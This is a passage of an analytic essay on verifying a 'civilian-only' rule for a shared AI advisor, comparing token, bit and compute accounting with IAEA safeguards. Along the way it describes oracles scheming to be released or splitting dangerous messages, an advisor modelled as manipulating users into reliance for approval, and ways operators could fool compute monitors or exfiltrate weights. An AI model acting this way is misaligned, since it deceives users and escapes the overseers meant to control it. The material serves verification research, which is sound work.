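Once the office has published an answer, the privacy loss does not grow, however long anyone studies it. Statisticians call this protection under *post-processing*. The office can therefore count the loss as if every reader remembers everything and passes it on. Unlike a register of documents, a privacy budget does not require tracking copies for as long as they exist.

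### Measured against the six conditions

| Condition | Register of secret disks | Privacy budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Fails, because a thief can copy or memorise the contents | Holds for the harm as defined |
| Conservation | Holds for disks, fails for contents | Fails, but the losses have a known ceiling |
| Measurability | Holds for disks, fails for contents | Holds in part |
| Threshold | Fails | Holds in part |
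| Delay | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Closure | Holds for disks, fails for contents | Fails |

The register satisfies three of the conditions only because it counts plastic objects. There is no threshold, since the number of disks is unrelated to the value of what is on them, and one page can matter more than a full vault. An enemy might need years to build something from a stolen design, but copying the design leaves no gap in the register, so inspectors would not know that this delay had begun.

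The privacy budget does better on necessity because its designers defined the harm narrowly. It covers only what the published figures add, so it excludes what a neighbour learns about Alice's diabetes from her pharmacist. Officials can set the threshold at a loss so small that it barely changes anyone's odds of harm, although the mathematics does not determine the cutoff.

It is more doubtful that privacy loss can be measured. The bureau has released its production code, along with demonstration products based on the 2010 census, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023). An outsider can therefore check that the method would give the stated loss. But nobody can measure the loss from the published tables as an inspector can weigh a can of plutonium. There is no closing stock to compare with the books, so an undeclared release would leave no shortfall.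 Outsiders have to trust that the bureau ran the published code on the real data and released nothing else.

The bureau cannot take back an answer, so an entry never closes, and the loss occurs as soon as the answer is released. Safeguards would be seriously weakened if entries never closed and removing material caused an immediate loss, because the IAEA detects a removal after it has happened. A privacy budget can still work under these conditions because the bureau refuses the next question before any harm occurs. To do this, it must control every answer drawn from the data and know in advance which secrets it is protecting.

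## Counting questions, tokens and bits

States that shared an AI advisor could not use a privacy budget like the census office's, because nobody can list in advance every answer that might help a weapons programme. They would need a count that works without such a list. Three candidates are the number of questions a member asks, the number of tokens in the advisor's answers, and the number of bits of information those answers can carry.

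### The same request in three units

Questions are the easiest to count, but they vary in size. An official can submit "Answer each of the following fifty questions" as one question. If the members forbid this, somebody has to decide whether "Which alloy should we use, and why?" is one question or two.

Tokens are better defined than questions. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Software splits text into tokens by fixed rules, so two inspectors who apply the same rules to the same transcript will get the same count. The count depends on the model's vocabulary, the list of all the tokens it can use, but members could agree on one vocabulary for accounting, whatever model they ran.

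An inspector can also count the tokens in an answer she does not understand. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that physical verification does not require an inspector to be as capable as the people she inspects, whereas checking what an AI can do requires comparable ability. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but it measures only how much the advisor wrote, and a one-word answer may rest on weeks of computation.

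A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If an answer can take N different forms, it carries at most log₂ N bits. An answer of L tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens can take V^L forms, so

maximum bits = log₂(V^L) = L × log₂ V

With a vocabulary of 200,000, each token carries at most 17.6 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 17,600 bits. Ordinary prose carries far fewer because many of its words are predictable.

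Suppose a chemist has a numbered list of 1,048,576 possible catalysts and wants the best one. She can ask whether it is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. Each answer halves the list, so twenty yes-or-no answers leave one catalyst (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). She could also find it with one question by asking for its number.

| Request | Questions | Tokens in the answers | Most bits the answers can carry |
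| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty yes-or-no questions | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "Which number on the list is best?" | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| "Write a report on the list" | 1 | 1,000 | 17,600 |

The first two requests give her the same information, but one uses twenty times as many questions as the other. Their figure of 20 bits assumes that the advisor can reply only "yes", "no" or a number on the list. If it could use any token, twenty tokens could carry 352 bits. The maximum number of bits therefore depends on which answers the members allow as well as on the answer's length.

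### What a limit on bits guarantees

Of the three units, only bits give a mathematical limit on how much the advisor can raise an asker's chance of success. Suppose she can receive at most ten bits, which means one of 1,024 possible answers. Without the advisor, she could pick one of those answers at random and act on it. One time in 1,024 she would pick the answer the advisor would have given and do just as well. The advisor therefore cannot multiply her chance of success by more than 1,024. In general, an answer of at most b bits can multiply it by at most 2^b.

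*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) builds a measure on this kind of limit to study accidental leaks, such as what an eavesdropper learns from the timing of someone's keystrokes. The measure, *maximal leakage*, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an output can raise the chance of guessing anything that depends on a secret. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Its value is the same if the eavesdropper decides what to guess only after seeing the output, needs only an approximate guess, or may guess several times.

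The limit also holds whatever the eavesdropper wants. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, showed that maximal leakage is still the upper limit when one replaces the chance of a correct guess with any non-negative gain from guessing well. A member of a shared advisor could therefore rely on the limit without knowing another member's purpose, which is what a civilian-only rule needs. The limit is also no higher than necessary, because according to *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), some combination of prior beliefs and payoffs always reaches it.

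The guarantee covers the most that an answer could carry, and averages can mislead. In an example from Issa and colleagues, applied here to an 80-bit secret, one system always reveals the first 11 bits. Another reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing, which averages about 10 bits. An eavesdropper has at least a one-in-eight chance of learning the whole secret from the second system, but only about a one in 590 billion billion chance of guessing it from the first. An inspector who recorded only average bits would wrongly rate the second system as safer.

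She would also have to count everything the asker can observe. If the advisor can refuse a yes-or-no question, there are three possible replies, which can carry up to 1.58 bits. The time it takes to reply can also carry information. Issa and colleagues cite an attack on an encrypted connection in which the timing of keystrokes cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, or about eight bits.

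The guarantee limits how much an answer can improve the asker's chances, but not how good they were to begin with. Suppose a state wants the one workable design among a billion possibilities. Twenty bits would raise its chance of picking it from one in a billion to about one in a thousand. If its own engineers had already narrowed the field to a thousand designs, ten bits would be enough to identify the workable one. Issa and colleagues describe the starting chance as "completely outside the control of the system designer".

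The guarantee is also too weak to be useful for answers of ordinary length, since a thousand tokens could multiply the asker's chance of guessing correctly by a number with about 5,300 digits. To restrain the asker's guesses, the members would have to limit answers to a few dozen bits, or two or three tokens.

### One bit can be worth more than a report

Even a strict limit on bits does not limit how valuable an answer can be. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, measured how much a telephone line or radio link could carry, whatever the messages meant. Liversidge (1987) likewise compares the communications engineer to the driver of a truckload of sealed packing cases. When researchers in other fields adopted the theory, Shannon warned in *The Bandwagon* (1956) that its importance had perhaps been "ballooned".

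The decision analyst Ronald Howard made the objection more precise. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same number of bits. Howard (1966) argued that no theory based only on probabilities could describe how much uncertainty matters to somebody who has to make a decision. He measured information by how much better that person could expect to do with it. In the usual notation,

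value = Σ P(y) × max E[u(a) | y] − max E[u(a)]

Here y is a message the person might receive, P(y) is its probability, a is an action open to them, and u(a) is the payoff from that action. The first term is the expected payoff if they choose the best action after hearing the message, and the second is the expected payoff if they choose without it. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes the difference as what a person should be willing to pay for the information.

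Suppose a health ministry can order one of two flu vaccines for the winter. The right one would prevent 10,000 deaths and the wrong one none. An honest advisor can tell the ministry which to order, an answer of one bit. Its value depends on the ministry:

| Ministry's position | Deaths prevented without the answer | Deaths prevented with it | Value of the bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks each vaccine equally likely to be right | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
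| Already 99 per cent sure | 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Cannot obtain either vaccine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A thousand-token history of influenza that would not change the order is worth nothing to any of the three, though it could carry 17,600 bits. In the first row, the bit doubles the expected number of deaths prevented, which is the most that one bit can do. If the right vaccine would prevent a million deaths, the same bit raises the expected number prevented by 500,000. A limit on bits therefore limits the factor by which the expected outcome can improve, but not the number of lives at stake.

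Howard's example concerns a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its rivals' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the company's best bid earns an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add 1/96, and learning the rivals' bid would add 27/96. The rivals' bid has a range twice as wide as the cost, so stating it to the same precision takes one more bit, but learning it is worth 27 times as much. Learning both adds 29/96, which is more than the 28/96 from adding the two values together. So even if an inspector could put a value on each answer, she could not add those values up as she adds kilograms.

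The standard formula also leaves out help with computation, which is probably much of what a superhuman advisor would provide. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination reveals nothing about the secret number, so its value under the standard formula is zero. But it cuts the number of combinations to try from 2⁴⁰ to 2²⁰. At one a second, trying them all would take about 12 days instead of 35,000 years. Halpern and Pass fix the formula by making the payoff depend on the computation used, so the value of the information also depends on the asker's computing power.

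*Information Systems in Management Science* calls it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to apply the definition of value to real business decisions. An inspector would find it even harder, because she would have to know what the state could do, what it already believed and what it wanted. The term u(a) represents what the state wanted, so if members counted value instead of bits, they would be back to judging purposes.

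The logs would not show an inspector how much a state gained from an answer, because the same answer can serve more than one purpose. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) analyses what happens when a decision-maker has a further, separate decision to make. Additional uses can only make information more valuable. A state with both a power industry and a weapons programme might therefore gain much more from an answer about metals than a state with only the industry, even if both answers had the same number of tokens.

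### Oracles with very short answers

Researchers who proposed limiting an oracle's output mostly wanted to stop it from persuading people to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume an arbitrarily intelligent system that could write at least one message that would get it released. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* may choose only from a short list of answers that its operators believe cannot get it released. If the operators want more general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter ones.

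A few bits can be very useful in this design because the operators write the list. In one example, they list research projects in several fields and ask which is most likely to succeed. They then fund the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Choosing from 1,024 projects takes only ten bits, but the answer is meaningful only because people have already described the projects. A state with better scientists could write a better list and get more from the same ten bits.

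Armstrong and O'Rourke also found that answers that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't check the first half before receiving the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The proposed remedy is to split a question only where people can verify each part separately before going on. This works against a scheming oracle, but a government that wants the dangerous combination would have no reason to stop and check.

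Two related proposals use other methods to limit how the oracle can affect the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes how to discourage an AI from affecting anything except through its message, but concedes that the message "can still be very dangerous". *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proposes putting the human operator in the box too. Layers of glass and concrete, with added noise, would cap the number of bits the operator could send out during a session. A similar room could stop an official from passing on an answer while she was inside, but she would remember the answer when she left.

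*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a mathematical model of a long series of answers, in which the advisor can increase the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advisor. Every message will pass a check on how far it alone can move the person, while this share keeps growing. The modelled advisor's objective is approval, and people who rely on it approve of it more. It can therefore give a slightly less useful answer that builds reliance and recover the loss later.

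In Oberman's numerical example, an advisor loses 0.1 units of approval when it gives an answer that builds the user's reliance, then gains 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting for 5 per cent less than the one before. The later gains total about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 in a session of 16 rounds, which is more. If the operators wipe the advisor's memory and the user's reliance returns to zero after every 15 rounds, the advisor has no reason to build that reliance.

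Counting questions is useful here, which is rare. The result comes from a deliberately simple model, and real users may well stay reliant after the advisor's memory is wiped. Counting also protects the user from the advisor, but a weapons ministry that wanted help could take notes and bring them to the next session.

### Why there is no significant quantity of answers

The IAEA can use one figure for plutonium in every country because the physics of a bomb is the same everywhere, but the harm from an answer depends on what the asker already knows. Ten bits could complete one state's research and be useless to another, so a limit that restrained the first would be needlessly strict for the second. Members could set a different limit for each state, but they would need to know how advanced its secret military research was. An equal limit would favour the members with the best laboratories,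 who need the advisor least.

Copying makes the problem worse. Ten members with 20 bits each can pool their answers and have 200. A member can also save each year's answers and combine them a decade later. The IAEA faces slow accumulation of plutonium too, but its inspectors can measure the plutonium, and they have no way to measure how much information a ministry has kept.

Several answers that are harmless separately can add up to a harmful one. Secrecy law has dealt with this problem for decades under the name *classification by compilation*. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 provided that officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for secrecy and that the separate items do not already reveal. The order does not set a threshold number of items. An official has to read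 them and judge, because two facts may be enough to reveal a new connection and ten thousand may not.

In 1979 the US government used a similar argument to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer said he had used unclassified sources. The government replied that it could restrict even public information if someone combined it in a way that threatened serious harm. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case that September after similar material appeared elsewhere, and the appeal court never ruled on the argument.

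The compilation rule is a discouraging precedent for counting. American officials knew far more about their own secrets than members of a shared advisor would know about one another's, and they still relied on judgment. Officials also usually know which items they are combining, whereas an advisor's members would see only the answers that passed through the advisor. The other information needed might be in a public library or a locked laboratory.

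### The three units against the six conditions

Measured against the conditions drawn from the nuclear case, the units compare as follows:

| Condition | Questions | Tokens | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Conservation | Fails | Fails | Fails, but the improvement in the asker's chances has a known ceiling |
| Measurability | Holds in part | Holds for recorded answers | Holds for the maximum, fails for the actual amount |
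| Threshold | Fails | Fails | Holds in part, at very low limits |
| Delay | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Closure | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A shared AI advisor is not necessary for existing weapons, which people designed without one. It might be necessary for a future weapon that no human could design unaided. Even then, a state would need a particular answer, not a particular number of tokens, and it could look for the same answer from another AI of similar ability.

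Tokens are the easiest of the three units to measure. If all members could check the channel, they could agree on how much the advisor had written to each of them. As with the census tables, however, an answer sent by another route would leave no shortfall in the count. Tokens mostly fail on delay because, although a state may need years to build something from an answer, the traffic does not show when it has started.

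### A crude limit

Members might still reasonably choose to limit tokens. The strongest argument is that a weapons programme involves thousands of engineering problems, and a state that took most of them to the advisor would generate a lot of text. If each member could receive only 100,000 tokens a year, about the length of a novel, a secret programme could not rely on the advisor for most of its engineering. The IAEA's significant quantity is also a disputed convention, and inspectors still find it useful. A token limit would be the same for everyone, and members could enforce it without accusing each other of bad faith.

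How well a limit on questions works depends on which questions a state gives up. A sensible government would drop the ones it values least, just as the ministry in the example would ask which vaccine to order and skip the history of influenza. A government that cares most about weapons would therefore give up medical research questions first. A cigarette allowance avoids this problem because each cigarette earns a smuggler about the same, whereas one answer can be worth more than all the others.

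A much stricter limit would give members the guarantee about guessing. An advisor that could send each state only 20 bits a year would still have civilian uses, such as picking the most promising of a million candidate medicines. It could equally pick the best of a million weapon components for a state that could list them. Members would lose nearly everything else they wanted from the advisor, including explanations of why the medicine should work.

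The comparison with the significant quantity also fails because physics sets no bounds on what the limit should be. A single bit might complete a weapon, while a million tokens of gardening advice would do no harm. Negotiators could still settle on 100,000 tokens because it was affordable and easy to remember. They could then say that a member under the limit had not used the advisor heavily, but that member might still have received the one answer its weapons programme needed.

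## Counting computation and balancing the machine's books

A token count covers only logged answers, but every answer takes computation, which happens on specialised chips that draw power and sit in a building. If inspectors knew how much computation a shared advisor's machines had done and how much the logged answers had required, they could look for unlogged use. Comparing the two amounts is the closest existing counterpart to material accountancy, and most plans for an "IAEA for AI" depend on something like it.

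### Plans for an IAEA for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international oversight body for AI similar to the IAEA. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the plans focus on chips. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe, resembles the NPT's bargain. Participating states would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to states that stayed out.

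According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Belfield has proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine a chip registry, limits on how many operations a chip may perform, and reviews of computing logs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also argues for a body with roughly the IAEA's role, but one that would make freely downloadable models safer instead of restricting them.

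Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military equipment. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study the analogy, but it doesn't identify what an inspectorate would count.

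Chips are the best candidate so far for this kind of accounting. Ansari writes that governments have focused on computation instead of data or software because they can detect it, deny it to others and quantify it. Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file, so an auditor can count chips much as inspectors count fuel assemblies at a reactor. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments can start counting with those companies.

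Missing chips are harder to find than missing plutonium because they emit no radiation that a detector could pick up. Ansari estimates that the hardware for verifying a treaty would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread, and that chip manufacturing, now limited to a few suppliers, may be less concentrated by then.

Most of these plans are about *training*, the long computation that produces a model. Members sharing an advisor would already have the model and would worry about what others asked it. Answering one question takes far less computation than training.

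### Subtracting the declared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) develops its plan from a framework the IAEA uses. Inspectors would have to check that declared computation happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large jobs, and that no data centres were hidden. Compute accounting addresses undeclared jobs at known data centres by comparing the computation a set of chips performed with its declared uses.

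Inspectors would first measure how long the chips were active, for example with an electricity meter on each server. They would then check the declared jobs by running random parts of them again on computers they trusted, and estimate how long those jobs should have taken. Counting in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), they would be left with

unexplained chip-hours = active chip-hours − chip-hours the declared work should have taken

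This is similar to the equation for material unaccounted for (MUF), but two of the terms are missing:

| Material balance | Computation balance |
| --- | --- |
| Opening stock | None, because nobody can store an unused chip-hour |
| Receipts | Active chip-hours, measured by meters |
| Shipments | Chip-hours that the declared work should have taken |
| Closing stock | None |
| MUF | Unexplained chip-hours |

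Chip-hours cannot be stored, so a state cannot save them up in secret, although it can keep whatever it computed with them. If the meters at a data centre were off for a month, nobody could measure that month's chip-hours later, whereas inspectors who return to Iran can still weigh the uranium.

The "shipments" term is much harder to establish than at a fuel plant, where an operator weighs each drum as it leaves. Nobody can weigh the computation in a finished job. Inspectors can work out how many operations the job required, but chips never reach their theoretical speed, and Baker and colleagues report that the share they achieve, called *utilisation*, varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. Their simplest method is to assume that the operator ran the job efficiently:

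chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose a chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, the declared work took 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the meters show 2.5 million active chip-hours:

| Utilisation that inspectors assume | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 per cent | 2.5 million | 0 |
| 50 per cent | 2.0 million | 0.5 million |
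| 62.5 per cent | 1.6 million | 0.9 million |

If inspectors assume 40 per cent utilisation and the operator achieves 62.5 per cent, the operator can hide 900,000 chip-hours of other work and the books will still balance. Assuming 62.5 per cent would instead make an honest operator who manages only 40 appear to be hiding a large job. The error would recur in every period, like that of a badly calibrated scale. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume high utilisation and help honest operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

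Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw. This would work better for a shared advisor than for training. A training program often repeats calculations to save memory, so the chip does more operations than the job requires, but a model that is only answering questions normally doesn't repeat calculations this way.

However, power draw may only narrow a server's work to a few possibilities, which could let an operator under-report it. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims the smaller figure for each server, 200 operations in total, but does the larger, 400 in total. To prevent this, inspectors could accept only combinations of claims that use the servers efficiently.

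A third method compares power use over time with the pattern each declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern.

### What engineers have measured

Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty needs most, such as counters built into the chip, are the least developed, while ordinary billing is the most developed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud company would multiply a customer's chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the seconds they were active, then check the total against the hours it billed. This would catch careless mistakes, but the same company would supply both figures, which is like auditing an operator's books without weighing any drums. A customer could also divide a job among several companies,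 so the plan needs them to share information.

Ansari cites results in which software distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody had systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Ansari also noted in April 2026 that no published study gave the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses, much as inspectors treat a MUF. Either the facility is doing its declared work, or the operator has replaced some of the question-answering with a training run. In the paper's model, training repeats its steps 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, a pattern inspectors could look for in the facility's power draw.

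Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current supplied to a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual kind of AI chip, using a coil that senses the current from outside. He then fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, which was answering questions and idling. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows in which the chip was doing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways.

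The result depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 per cent of declared idle time. That mistake is obvious, but an operator who slipped forbidden work into the recording might train the monitor to accept it. The method is also less useful for a shared advisor than for a ban on training, because answering a forbidden question is the same kind of work as answering a permitted one. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the monitor could distinguish the two from the current.

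Other researchers have worked on checking which model produced an answer. One test is to give the declared model the same question and see whether it writes the same text. Small rounding differences between chips can change the text, so an operator could blame them for any mismatch. *DiFR* (2025) found that these differences are small enough to allow for. From 300 tokens of output, its test could almost perfectly separate the declared model from a version with its numbers rounded to four bits, which is cheaper to run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact output on four types of NVIDIA chip, which would prevent an operator from blaming a mismatch on rounding.

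Some methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that an operator could pass such a test by writing any text and then calculating the internal values the model would have had for it. A match therefore shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

Some chips can also sign a statement that a particular model produced a particular answer, using a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the components are ready for commercial use, but that Amazon's and Google's main AI services do not offer such signatures to customers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any. It estimates that companies could provide them within two or three years if a regulator required it. Rival governments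 may want stronger protection than commercial customers do. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the sealed areas and related security features of Intel and AMD processors.

Engineers have shown they can detect a forbidden type of work on a GPU and confirm which model wrote a passage. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until they have been researched and tested much more.

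### A year on 10,000 chips

An example shows how much a good balance could miss. It makes these assumptions:

- The shared advisor runs on 10,000 chips, which are active all year.
- Inspectors can explain 99 per cent of the chip-hours, which is optimistic given the uncertainty about utilisation.
- Each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second.
- A long answer has 10,000 tokens.

The chips work for 87.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 8,760), so the unexplained 1 per cent is 876,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of chips working for several months. A secret training run on 5,000 of the chips for three months would take about 11 million chip-hours, more than 12 times the unexplained amount. Even if 1 per cent were the standard deviation of the balance rather than its total error, inspectors could reliably detect a diversion of about 2.9 million chip-hours,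 which is well below what the training run would use.

If somebody used the unexplained chip-hours to answer questions, the chips would generate about 3.2 trillion tokens (876,000 × 3,600 × 1,000), or roughly 315 million long answers. One answer takes a single chip ten seconds, about one part in 30 billion of the year's computation.

The assumed speed could be far too high for a superhuman advisor, which might also write a great deal of hidden reasoning before it answers. The table shows how many answers the same 876,000 chip-hours would produce if answers were more expensive:

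| Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per answer, including reasoning | Answers in the unexplained 1 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 315 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 1 million | 32,000 |

Each answer in the last row takes 10,000 times as much computation as one in the first, yet 32,000 of them could still go undetected. At the reprocessing plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect through accountancy was 33 significant quantities, so they had to rely on seals and cameras to cover smaller losses. Even for the answers in the table that take the most computation, the number that could go undetected is nearly a thousand times as large.

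Balancing the books more often does not help much. If inspectors did so every hour with the same 1 per cent error, 100 chip-hours would still be unexplained, enough for 36,000 long answers at the original speed. They would have to balance the books every tenth of a second to reduce the unexplained computation to one answer.

A balance would reveal a single question only if the advisor worked on it for a very long time. Running 1,000 chips on one problem for six weeks would use about a million chip-hours, more than the whole unexplained amount. If the most dangerous answers took that much computation, compute accounting would be much more useful than it appears from the table. No one can know in advance whether they would for a system more capable than any expert, and a state might get the same answers by asking many questions that each take less computation.

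### Matching answers instead of weighing them

Inspectors at a store of sealed plutonium cans can check each can, so they do not rely on a yearly balance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes something similar for data centres. A device would record the time and a *hash* of all the data entering or leaving. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, which changes if the data changes but does not reveal it. If the operator could later show that its declared jobs produced exactly that traffic, the inspectors would know that the machines had not communicated about anything else.

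For a shared advisor, every answer that left the building would then need a corresponding logged question. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of logged questions and check whether the hashes matched. Even one unlogged answer would leave traffic that no declared job explained, so this method could detect omissions that a 1 per cent balance cannot. The method depends on the device covering every connection, and an engineer could still photograph a screen.

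Somebody would also have to keep the questions so that inspectors could run them again. Baker and colleagues expect this to be a problem for classified material and suggest that large users store their own records and produce them on request. Inspectors could check the answers on a computer that both sides guarded and that revealed only whether they matched. Storing the records would cost about 0.01 per cent as much as producing the answers.

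### Copies and hidden machines

All of these methods cover declared machines, but the advisor is software. Its abilities are in its *weights*, the numbers that training produced. Baker and colleagues use an example model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. At the storage price they quote, a $90 drive could hold 14 copies. A far larger advisor might need several drives. If an engineer copied the weights, the original would still be on its servers and the declared machines' books would still balance.

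The advisor's weights are a rare case in which limiting output gives real protection. Each token carries at most 17.6 bits, so sending the 140 gigabytes of weights out through the advisor's answers would take at least 64 billion tokens, or 640,000 years under a limit of 100,000 tokens a year. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive and carrying them out.

People already routinely copy models whose developers publish the weights. Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that ordinary software lets people run reduced versions of such models on home computers, outside any monitoring. A shared advisor's weights would presumably be secret, but a single theft could also put copies outside monitoring, because no inspector could confirm that the thief had deleted every one.

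A stolen copy still needs chips to run on, so inspectors could look for undeclared machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests using sales records, satellite images and visits to places with large power supplies, including every aluminium smelter, in case someone has turned one into a data centre. These methods could find the thousands of chips needed to train a model, but a state that only wanted to ask questions might need a single rack, in a room that looked like an ordinary office.

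Such a state could probably get the chips. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of NVIDIA chips in about eight months before the US Department of Justice broke it up in 2025. At $30,000 each, a price Baker and colleagues use, that is more than 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among the ways to find hidden machines, but these work best when many people know the secret, and few would need to know about one rack.

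The number of chips that a state has to hide is also falling. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall like this. A margin of error that hid a thousand answers one year might hide many thousands a few years later, even if the inspectors' instruments were just as accurate.

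### What members could learn from the balance

If the balance were accurate to 1 per cent, members could be fairly confident that nobody had run a second advisor on 500 or more of the declared chips all year, or produced billions of unlogged long answers at the original speed. This would matter because a member hosting the machines would have the best opportunity to give its own ministries extra access.

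Counting computation could not rule out a small hidden copy of the advisor. A copy running on eight chips all year would use 0.08 per cent of the computation and could write 25 million long answers. Matching the traffic would be the better check for such a copy, provided that its answers left through a monitored connection.

The balance would also not show what anyone had asked. Fifty chip-hours spent on a crop disease would look the same on the meters as fifty spent on centrifuge rotors, and rerunning the questions would confirm only that the declared model had answered both. Members who opened the logs could see which question was about rotors, but not why anyone had asked it.

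## What a count could verify about a civilian-only rule

A count of computation does not show what a question was for, so states that share an advisor could adopt rules that are narrower than "civilian use only" and easier to check. They could keep a complete log of questions and answers, give each state an equal quota, close certain topics, or release every answer to all members.

Suppose three states share the advisor. State A hosts the machines, state B has large car and arms industries, and state C has a long coastline and imports wheat. Any of them might ask these questions:

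| Question | Civilian use | Military use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which alloy would make a pressed panel a fifth lighter at the same strength? | Car doors | Missile bodies |
| How can underwater microphones locate the source of a sound in this sea? | Tracking whales | Finding submarines |
| How much wheat will our country harvest this year? | Planning imports | Judging how long the country could withstand a blockade |

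As with the centrifuge rotor, a car maker and a missile maker could both ask the alloy question in these words and get the same answer. One engineering company may make both.

The ocean question has two uses because the same physics locates whales and submarines. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a noise two seconds before another, the source is about 3 km closer to the first. Temperature and depth bend the sound's path, and a good model makes the same correction for a whale as for a submarine's engine. Large whales and ships' machinery both make low-pitched sounds, so the members could not separate the two uses by limiting the model to certain frequencies.

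### A log that each state can check

A log could work much like shipment records, which the sender and the receiver both keep. When B asks a question, its terminal stores the question and the answer and calculates a code, called a hash, from them. The advisor's machines enter the same code in the log under B's name. Each new code also depends on the one before it, so nobody can delete an old entry without changing all the later codes. Every month the three states receive the full list, and each checks that its own codes are there.

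An inspector would verify that the two sets of records match, which doesn't require anyone to know what the questions were about. If B holds an answer that is not in the log, the host has left out an entry. If the log contains an entry that B has no record of, somebody else may have used B's access, or B may have destroyed its copy.

This check protects B against false entries better than it protects the others against B. If A's own ministries question the machines without logging it, B and C have no records that would reveal it. If A secretly answers extra questions for B, both have a reason to hide it. Inspectors would therefore still need to look for unlogged use, by checking whether the logged questions account for the computation used or the traffic leaving the building.

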